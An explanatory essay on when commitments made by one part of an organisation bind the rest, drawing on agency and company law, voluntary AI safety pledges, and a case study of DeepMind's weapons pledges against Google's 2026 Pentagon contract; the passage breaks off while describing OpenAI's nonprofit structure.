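# Whether commitments made by one part of an organisation bind the rest of it

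## What it means for a part to bind the whole

An organisation makes promises through people and offices, as when a chief executive signs a contract, a subsidiary publishes a policy or a committee announces a rule. Deciding when such a promise binds the rest of the organisation is a standard problem in company law and in the law of agency (the rules on when one person's acts count as another's), and philosophers who study collective action ask a similar question. This matters for artificial intelligence because AI companies have made many public promises about safety and the uses they will allow, while their models often pass through parent companies, partners, cloud providers and contractors.

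Suppose the safety team at an AI laboratory announces that no customer will get a new model until outside experts have tested it. The laboratory belongs to a larger group. A sister company runs the cloud service through which most customers reach the model, the parent company sets launch dates, and a contractor holds a copy that it adapts for a government client. Any one of them could put the untested model into use without anyone on the safety team breaking their word. Whether the organisation would have broken its word depends on whether the team made the promise only for itself or also on behalf of the laboratory or the whole group.

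A promise can bind an organisation in law or in practice. It binds in law when a court or regulator can hold the organisation to it or penalise a breach. It binds in practice when the people who control the promised conduct act on it, whether or not a court could make them. Either can happen without the other. The cloud company's managers may delay every launch until the tests are complete, because they agree with the policy or because their engineers would otherwise resign, even though nobody could sue them for going ahead. Conversely, a contract may require the tests, but the people who run the launch may never have read it. If they launch the model untested, the customer has a claim for damages, but the model is already in use.

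If a promise binds in neither sense, some moral obligation may remain, usually on particular people. The team leader who made the announcement invited outsiders to rely on it, and owes them at least an honest effort to get the tests done and a warning if they will not happen. Executives who let the announcement stand because it helped with recruitment or sales benefited from that trust, so they owe something too. It is much harder to say what the contractor owes if it never heard of the promise and gained nothing from it.

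### Authority to speak for an organisation

In agency law, the organisation is the principal and the person who acts for it is the agent. Actual authority is the power to commit the organisation that the organisation has given the agent. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the test for it from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under this test, the agent must reasonably believe at the time of acting, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. The principal can convey this through a board resolution, a job description, or a long habit of letting the same person make similar announcements.

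Apparent authority arises when an organisation has led outsiders to reasonably believe that the speaker has power to commit it, even if the speaker has none. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never come solely from the acts of the supposed agent. The person who relied on it must prove that the organisation caused the belief, that they relied on it to their detriment, and that the reliance was reasonable.

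A safety researcher cannot acquire the power to commit a laboratory by claiming it in an interview. But the laboratory may be bound if it gives the researcher the title of head of deployment policy, sends them to brief customers and posts the briefing on its website. An internal memo reserving every release decision to the chief executive would then be a weak defence, since customers never saw it. The laboratory can create this appearance of authority only for itself. The parent company must itself have given outsiders grounds to believe that the researcher speaks for it too.

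An organisation can still become bound by a promise made without either kind of authority if it later accepts the promise, which is called ratification. It can do so explicitly or through its conduct. A company that learns the terms of an unauthorised promise and keeps the money a customer paid in return has normally ratified it, and courts then treat the promise roughly as if the speaker had had authority when making it. Silence is harder to interpret. For example, a parent company that leaves a subsidiary's safety pledge on the group website for three years has not obviously adopted it.

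These rules presuppose a speaker who can be an agent. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law excludes machines and computer programs from being agents, even when they act as intermediaries. The point came up in a small dispute in Canada after Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the reduced rate, though it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon.

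In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's, and the airline seems never to have put it that way. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no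 reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot had authority to make promises, so the case is a poor precedent for the view that an AI system can make commitments on its owner's behalf. The case is more useful for its reasoning that a company cannot disown some sections of its website if customers cannot tell which ones. But the chatbot was part of Air Canada, and when the parts are separate companies, one does not by default speak for another.

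### When the parts are separate companies

The law treats each company as a separate legal person, so one company's promises do not automatically bind its affiliates, meaning its parent, its subsidiaries and other companies under the same control. The US Supreme Court explained this rule of separate legal personality and its limits in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reproduced by FindLaw). In 1965 a food company then called CPC International set up a wholly owned subsidiary to take over a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, and the subsidiary continued to pollute the site as the previous owner had. The federal government later sued the parent under a 1980 statute that makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for cleanup, which in this case would cost tens of millions of dollars.

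The Court held that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. As an exception, a court may disregard the separation between them when a shareholder has misused the corporate form for a wrongful purpose, especially fraud. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. A parent is also liable for its own acts. If CPC's own people had run the plant's handling of hazardous waste, CPC was an operator of the plant, even though a subsidiary owned it.

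The trial judge had found CPC liable largely because its executives filled the subsidiary's board and senior posts. The Supreme Court thought this was the wrong evidence. People who hold posts in both companies "change hats", and courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The Court looked instead at the parent's relation to the plant. It found some evidence that CPC was involved there, because a CPC official with no position at the subsidiary had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide what followed from this evidence.

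*Bestfoods* concerned pollution under one statute and involved no promises, but its presumption about which company a shared executive is acting for carries over fairly naturally to commitments. An executive who sits on the boards of both parent and subsidiary and announces a safety rule at the subsidiary is presumed to speak only for the subsidiary, unless something indicates otherwise.

English courts have considered the opposite arrangement, in which a parent company publishes a policy for the whole group and a subsidiary fails to follow it. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambians living near the Nchanga copper mine sued both the Zambian company that ran it and its British parent, Vedanta Resources, alleging that toxic discharges had damaged their health and farmland since 2005. Vedanta argued that holding a parent liable would extend negligence law beyond any established category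 and contradict separate legal personality. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Briggs wrote that "there is nothing special or conclusive about the bare parent/subsidiary relationship" and that the ordinary principles on when one person owes a duty of care over another's harmful activities apply to parent companies too.

In *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care for Environmental and Human Rights Impacts* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), Robert McCorquodale, a barrister who represented two organisations that intervened in the case, discusses how the court treated public statements. A parent may take on a duty of care if it goes beyond proclaiming group-wide policies and uses training, supervision and enforcement to see that subsidiaries follow them. It may also take one on if its published materials present it as supervising subsidiaries in this way when it does not. The failure to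 supervise is then itself the fault, because the parent has abandoned a responsibility it publicly assumed. The court considered Vedanta's own publications about environmental standards at the mine enough to make the claim against it well arguable.

Two years later the court applied the same reasoning to Shell. Communities in the Niger Delta blamed oil spills on a Nigerian subsidiary and argued that the parent shared responsibility for its operations. According to the UK Supreme Court's own summary of its judgment, *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* (2021), the judges below appeared to accept, wrongly, that group-wide policies can never give rise to a duty of care. They may also have given too much weight to control. The test is how far the parent took over or shared the management of the relevant activity, and a parent can control a subsidiary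 without doing either. Shell had organised approvals along business lines that sat above its formal corporate lines. A trial would have to establish how much authority the parent delegated and how the arrangement worked in practice.

Neither case has produced a finding of liability. Both rulings concerned whether the claims could go ahead in England. Vedanta and its subsidiary settled in January 2021 "without admission of liability", according to the joint statement in Leigh Day's *Vedanta Zambia* (2021). The Shell litigation continues. According to Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors, the High Court in June 2025 rejected an argument that Nigerian law shields the parent from claims over pipeline spills. The Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* gives May 2027 as the start of the liability trial.

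The duty is also narrower than the policy that gives rise to it. It protects people whom the subsidiary's activity injures, so someone who simply wants the group to follow its published framework has no claim in negligence. The duty may also discourage parents from making the statements on which it depends. Bradshaw, in a note on *Vedanta*, warned that without mandatory rules on due diligence, parents may stop reporting fully on how they manage their groups. McCorquodale saw a risk that some would avoid setting group-wide standards at all. An AI company's parent faces the same choice when deciding whether to issue a safety framework in its own name or leave that to the laboratory.

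### Public pledges and consumer law

Much of what AI companies have promised is in neither a contract nor a group policy of this kind. The best-known example dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do.

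The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is three pages long, and only "companies" make promises in it. It doesn't mention subsidiaries, affiliates or contractors, though it acknowledges generally that different actors have different responsibilities. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than the current best model of "the company making the commitment". In a group with two laboratories, that could mean the group's best model or the best model of the laboratory that signed. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

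A voluntary pledge of this sort can acquire legal force through the rules against deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary" (2023)*, a legal commentary published four days after the White House event, explains how this would work. Senior officials from each company affirmed the principles in public, and several companies repeated them on their websites. If a company tells consumers that it follows a set of principles and then does not, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive, even if the company adopted the principles voluntarily. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring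 personal data from Europe. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

The obvious difficulty, which the commentary concedes, is that many of the commitments are vague or concern future action. It replies that the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so hedging in the small print may not protect a company. That is persuasive for the promises to test models before release and to report their limitations, but less so for a promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks, which almost any research budget would satisfy. Private individuals also cannot sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on whether officials choose to act, and most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements that tested no legal theory. Because the offence is making the statement, the natural defendant is the company that made it. An affiliate that never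 repeated the pledge is much safer, and so, probably, is a company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it.

Whether the pledges have bound in practice is a separate matter. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 combinations independently, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The totals ran from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, with a mean of 53%. Security of model weights came out worst: eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

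A company may have scored low because it disclosed little as much as because it did little, since the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. High scores can also mislead. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. The scores also cannot show that a pledge changed what a company did, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

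The most telling indicator for the imaginary safety team is whether a company empowers its trust and safety staff. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, because they built safety assessments into their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to block malicious users. Wang and colleagues otherwise treat each company as one unit, and judge it by its flagship model when an indicator concerns a particular model. A single score therefore covers a laboratory, a cloud business and a range of consumer products, and readers cannot tell from it whether a rule that one division adopted also held in the others.

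### Whether a group has one will

Scoring a company as a unit assumes that it has a single position from which it could depart. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) why a group of reasonable people may not have one. For example, three directors might agree to release a model only if it has passed its tests and its safeguards are ready, but disagree about whether those conditions are met.

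| | Has the model passed its tests? | Are the safeguards ready? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The board finds by two votes to one that the model has passed and by two to one that the safeguards are ready, yet it refuses, also by two to one, the release that should follow under its own rule. If the chair puts the two conditions to a vote and draws the conclusion from the results, the model is released, but if the chair asks only about release, it is not. One spokesperson could truthfully announce that the board considers both conditions met, and another that the board is against release.

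The problem extends beyond this particular set of votes. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can meet four requirements at once: it accepts any consistent views the members may hold, gives every member equal weight, treats every proposition the same way, and always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments on connected questions like these. A group that wants a coherent position has to give up at least one of them. It can let the votes on the conditions settle the conclusion, though it will then sometimes do what most of its members oppose, or it can let one person decide. List and Pettit think groups organised in some such way can be agents in their own right, with views that do not simply mirror their members'. But the coherence comes from the procedure, so an organisation that has no settled procedure, or that sends the tests to one department and the safeguards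 to another, may have no single view for its spokesperson to report.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe one another once they have undertaken something together. In her usual example, two people agree to go for a walk. On her account, they now have a joint commitment, which they created by each openly expressing readiness to be part of it. Because they made it together, neither can end it alone. If one of them turns down a side road without a word, that person violates the commitment without ending it, and the other is entitled to object. Someone who makes a personal decision, by contrast, can drop it at will. Gilbert extends the idea to large groups whose members jointly commit themselves to accept what some person or body decides for them.

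If Gilbert is right, a division that helped make a company-wide safety policy cannot release itself by announcing that it no longer agrees. This view is open to dispute. Michael Bratman, who explains shared activity through the interlocking plans of individuals, holds that the obligations usually found in it come from ordinary moral principles about the expectations people raise in others, and that acting together does not create them by itself. Gilbert's theory is also limited, because the parties to a joint commitment owe its obligations only to one another. A contractor that never expressed readiness to join is not a party, and neither is the public, so an outsider who wants to hold the division to the policy needs another basis, such as a promise made directly to outsiders.

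### Five questions for any such promise

An outsider can judge fairly well what a promise is worth by asking five questions about it. The questions apply equally to a research subsidiary's pledge about weapons, a licence attached to a downloadable model, and a peace agreement that only part of an armed movement accepts.

1. Who spoke? The answer should be a named company, body or person. "We", on a website that several affiliates share, does not settle it.
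2. With what authority? The evidence may be a charter, a board resolution or a contract, or else something the organisation did that gave outsiders reason to believe the speaker.
3. Who controls the conduct promised? These are the people who can start or stop a launch, or who hold a copy of the model, and they may work for a different company from the speaker.
4. Who can change the promise? A policy that its author can edit overnight is worth less than a term that needs the other side's consent.
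5. Who can enforce it? It may be a party to a contract, an injured person or a regulator, and in some cases it is nobody.

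## DeepMind's pledges on weapons and Google's contract with the Pentagon

DeepMind is an AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London and sold to Google in 2014. Between the sale and 2018, the laboratory, its founders and Google each promised to keep AI out of some or all military work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models, which DeepMind builds, for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. DeepMind and the Google staff who sell its models belong to one corporate group and answer to the same chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

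### Four promises

The earliest promise was a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, quotes Hassabis's description of it: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". TIME's 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, also refers to a pledge that Hassabis extracted from Google when he joined.

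On this account, Google made the promise to the people who sold it DeepMind. Like the parties to any contract, the two sides could change or waive the term without telling anyone else. The condition covered every military use, including software that schedules lorry repairs.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. According to the institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed. The announcement defines the weapons as systems that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excludes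 drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its three founders also signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who worked for Google, not DeepMind, according to Quartz's *Top AI researchers say they won't make killer robots*. DeepMind's signature covered the laboratory's work regardless of who ran it, while Hassabis's covers his own work even if he changes employer. Neither signature committed Google. The announcement called the laboratory "Google DeepMind", so some readers may have thought that Google had joined too, but a claim of apparent authority would need evidence that Google itself had encouraged that belief.

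Google had published its own policy the month before. It had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven, and roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google decided not to renew the contract and, days after confirming this, published its AI Principles. These ruled out AI for weapons and for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or help others do so. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" but also stated "a willingness to adapt our approach". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not specify how Google or its parent company, Alphabet, would be accountable for following them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges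 Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

| Promise | Who made it | Who could change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale condition, 2014 | Google | Google and the sellers together | The sellers |
| Organisation's pledge, 2018 | DeepMind | DeepMind, or Google as its owner | Nobody directly |
| Personal pledges, 2018 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Dean and others | Each signer, for themselves | Nobody |
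| AI Principles, 2018 | Google | Google | Nobody directly |

A consumer regulator might still act on the two corporate statements, as it might on the White House pledges.

The promises also forbid different things. Suppose an army uses a DeepMind model to pick out possible targets in satellite images, and an officer decides on every strike. That breaches the sale condition, because it is a military use, but not the 2018 pledge, because a person makes the final decision to kill. Whether it breaches Google's principles depends on whether they are applied to the model, which has a general purpose, or to the targeting system that contains it, which exists to help injure people.

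### How DeepMind lost the power to keep its word

DeepMind could refuse to build weapons itself, but it needed some power over Google to control what others did with its technology, and its leaders spent years trying to get it. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the negotiations. DeepMind's leaders proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use. The founders believed that no single company should control very powerful AI, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

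Had the talks succeeded, a separate body could have turned down a military sale that Google wanted to make, but only if it owned the models or held a veto over licensing them. Otherwise it could only have objected. Because the talks failed, DeepMind's managers could object to a use of their technology, but Google could overrule or replace them, so DeepMind could keep its pledge only as long as Google let it.

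Turner quotes Hassabis telling his biographer that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through a structure that would work even if the people involved could not rely on one another. He drew a lesson from this period and later worked on building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety issue came up. The resulting influence may sometimes matter a lot, but it gives him no right to stop anything, and outsiders cannot observe whether he uses it.

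In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and Dean its chief scientist, both reporting to Pichai, according to 21CTO's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. The merger made the 2018 pledge much harder to keep. Until then, the laboratory could honour most of it by choosing its own research projects. Now its main product was Gemini, a general-purpose model that Google sells to all kinds of customers. Keeping DeepMind's technology out of weapons therefore meant restricting Google's most important AI product, and Google's sales staff, its lawyers and ultimately Pichai made those decisions.

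The merger had an even larger effect on the sale condition. If Gemini counts as technology "coming out of DeepMind", the condition barred Google from selling its main models to any army. Yet by 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, and TIME wrote that the 2014 pledge "is no more". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified service that runs on Gemini. The sellers may have released Google from the condition in private, as they were entitled to do. If they did not, only they can sue for its breach, and the best known of them is now a senior executive at Google.

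### Google drops the weapons clause

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post that replaced the 2018 principles. The new ones, in Google's *Responsible AI*, commit the company to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress, and no longer list applications that it will not pursue. Google now assesses whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks", and considers whether a customer wants a bespoke system or general-purpose technology that is already widely available. The 2018 text included both considerations but also excluded weapons outright. Without that exclusion, Google weighs a weapons project like any other proposal. The post cites global competition over AI as the reason for the change and argues that democracies should lead in AI.

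Hassabis defended the revision a few days later in the Axios interview *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. "We're the same people who we were yesterday." He thought circumstances had changed. Many companies now offered capable models, so he believed Google's abstention would do less than before to keep the technology from militaries. He also thought Western democratic values were under threat and Google had a duty to help where it was unusually able to, for example with defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them, and he trusted Google's committees and senior staff to handle the trade-offs.

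Turner quotes a stronger version from another interview, in which Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this cannot be true of the document, since Hassabis had just helped remove two prohibitions from it. Turner is right about the document, but Hassabis's claim about values is more defensible, because a person can keep the same values and decide that a rule no longer serves them. However, outsiders can't check someone's values the way they can check a rule. The reassurance that the same people are in charge also lasts only as long as they are, and eighteen months later Hassabis no longer ran the unit.

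The revision probably protected Google legally. Google openly dropped the clause fourteen months before it signed the classified contract, so a regulator would struggle to show that it was deceiving anyone about its policy at the time. The same reasoning does not cover DeepMind's 2018 pledge, because the post does not mention the pledge and Hassabis had just repeated the view behind it.

### The classified contract

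The April 2026 agreement extends an existing Pentagon contract. It lets the Pentagon connect to Gemini from classified networks, which have no link to the public internet. Staff use these networks to plan missions, analyse intelligence and select targets. Google Public Sector, the arm that sells to US government bodies, confirmed the arrangement. Outsiders know the terms only from press reports, the first of which appeared in The Information.

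Under the contract, Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Contracts normally impose duties with "shall" or "must", whereas "should not" reads as advice. The clause also does not define "appropriate".

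Google reportedly has no veto over particular uses, either. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads Google's terms as requiring it to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but cautioned that other terms might undercut the guarantee, because OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

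Stricter wording would have solved only part of the problem. Google cannot see what anyone asks Gemini on a classified network or how they use the answers, so it would seldom learn of a breach. The employees who opposed the deal made this point before Google signed and concluded that only refusing all classified work would guarantee that Google had no part in such harms.

The weapons clause is also looser than the 2018 pledge, which covers any weapon that kills without a person making the final decision. Under the clause, an operator who watches the system and can step in might count as "appropriate human oversight". In *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), Cameron Chell, the chief executive of the drone maker Draganfly, said the United States had settled on this kind of supervision, a "man on the loop", because adversaries who use AI decide so quickly. He added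 that a human still makes the final decision. If so, American practice stays within the pledge for now, but the contract would not require the Pentagon to keep it there.

Google maintains that its position is unchanged, and a spokesperson said the company remained committed to a consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also had a commercial argument for the contract, since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it refused.

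Google still turns down some weapons work. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice, and on 11 February 2026 it told the government it was withdrawing. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google has a review process that can stop a project, which is the best evidence for Hassabis's faith in its committees.

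The withdrawal fits the distinction Google drew in 2025 between bespoke and general-purpose technology, but it fits the 2018 pledge less well. A commander who directs a swarm by voice may be making the final decision to kill, in which case the pledge would have allowed the project. But a general-purpose model on a classified network could end up in a weapon that the pledge forbids, and Google might never find out.

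### Opposition from staff

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the deal, and Google confirmed the deal the day after they sent the letter. The signers included senior DeepMind researchers and more than 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher. That is far fewer than the petition against Project Maven attracted, and this time Google did not back down. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used to organise, and that layoffs had weakened workers' position across the industry.

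Turner gives the fullest account of an attempt to stop the contract from inside, though it is one participant's account and he is openly angry about the outcome. In January 2026 he began campaigning against Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use", he turned to that issue. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior staff gave it a first review, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff. He learned of the deal through a group chat at 11.45 one night, and he left on 9 June.

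Turner had placed most of his hope in Dean, whose work on Gemini made him very hard to replace. Dean had spoken out against using AI for autonomous weapons and had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner met him for lunch and wanted him to threaten to resign if Google signed the contract. He guesses that Dean didn't, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits.

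Turner's account is most reliable on what he saw himself. He knows that the senior policy staff never gave him their verdict on his proposal, and the anonymous researcher agreed with him that Google had never clearly told staff about the contract. His guess about Dean is weaker, because the Pentagon was insisting on the same language from every supplier, so Dean could have threatened to leave and failed. Turner does not spell it out, but in his account Google never appears to have needed DeepMind's consent. The chief executive of the laboratory that built the model could forward a proposal about the contract, but nothing in the account suggests that he could stop Google from signing it.

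In May DeepMind's British staff sought some formal power through union recognition. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind backed a joint bid with another union, Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people at the London office, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The members want Google to restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that there had been no general vote of employees.

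A union agreement could turn a policy that Google can change alone into a term that it needs the unions' consent to change. But British law would give the unions little help in getting such a term. The statutory recognition procedure obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and courts presume that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it is in writing and says that it is enforceable. An individual right to refuse would protect the person who refuses but would not limit what Google sells.

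Staff have continued to resign. A Google director left in June, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have "no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use of its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people.

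Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google responded that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI principles. Since the principles were revised in 2025, a military contract can easily comply with them. The Pentagon contract was still in force at the start of December 2026.

### Whether a signer can stay at Google

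Turner argues that the people who signed the 2018 pledge in their own names cannot stay in their jobs without explanation. They promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but their employer now supplies its best models, without binding limits, to a military that wants such weapons, and they keep improving those models. He thinks an honest signer would explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or leave.

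On a reasonable reading of "support", a signer supports such weapons if they knowingly help provide something that a customer is using, or is likely to use, to build or operate them, and could have declined. If the word covered any work that might help someone build such a weapon, the pledge would be impossible to keep, because most chip designers and many mathematicians would be in breach. Limiting it to work that a person intends for weapons would let a signer supply an army with anything, as long as they never asked what it was for.

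On that reading, the evidence does not yet show a breach. IBTimes UK points out that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets on their own. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems. But the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for a group devoted to autonomous warfare, so such a use is plausible in the future. Because Google gave up the means of finding out whether it happens, a signer who waits for proof may never get it.

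A signatory's position in the organisation also matters. A researcher who signed in 2018 and has no say over sales can plausibly stay and argue, but Hassabis ran the unit that makes the model and helped remove the rule that might have stopped the sale. Nor can he say that he was only acting in his official role, because a personal pledge covers everything the person does, in any post. Of Turner's three courses, a public explanation seems the least that Hassabis owes to those who took his signature seriously. He explained the change in Google's policy in a 2025 interview, but that was before the classified contract, so the interview cannot show how the contract is consistent with the pledge.

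Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years. He said that he and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, a company to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor and will supply cloud services, according to statements reproduced in *Who is Jeff Dean?* (2026). The argument about staying now applies to Dean only for the roughly three months between the contract and his exit.

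On the same day, Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. A spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai. A change of management does not end the pledge DeepMind made as an organisation, but the executive in charge of the models is no longer the one who negotiated the 2014 condition. Suleyman's pledge still applies to him at Microsoft, where he leads work on AI. Microsoft has also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

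## OpenAI's nonprofit promises and the company it controls

Google, which owns DeepMind, could override DeepMind's promises. The founding promises of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came from a nonprofit that controls the company that builds and sells the models. The nonprofit can replace every director of the company, which is far more power than DeepMind ever had over Google, so in principle it should find its promises easier to keep.

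### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and training large models costs more than donors were likely to give. In 2019 the nonprofit therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors capped returns. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and Microsoft invested in it that year.

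Altman later said the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many, as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors also disliked the cap, and SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a change of structure, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the for-profit and said that this "will not change."

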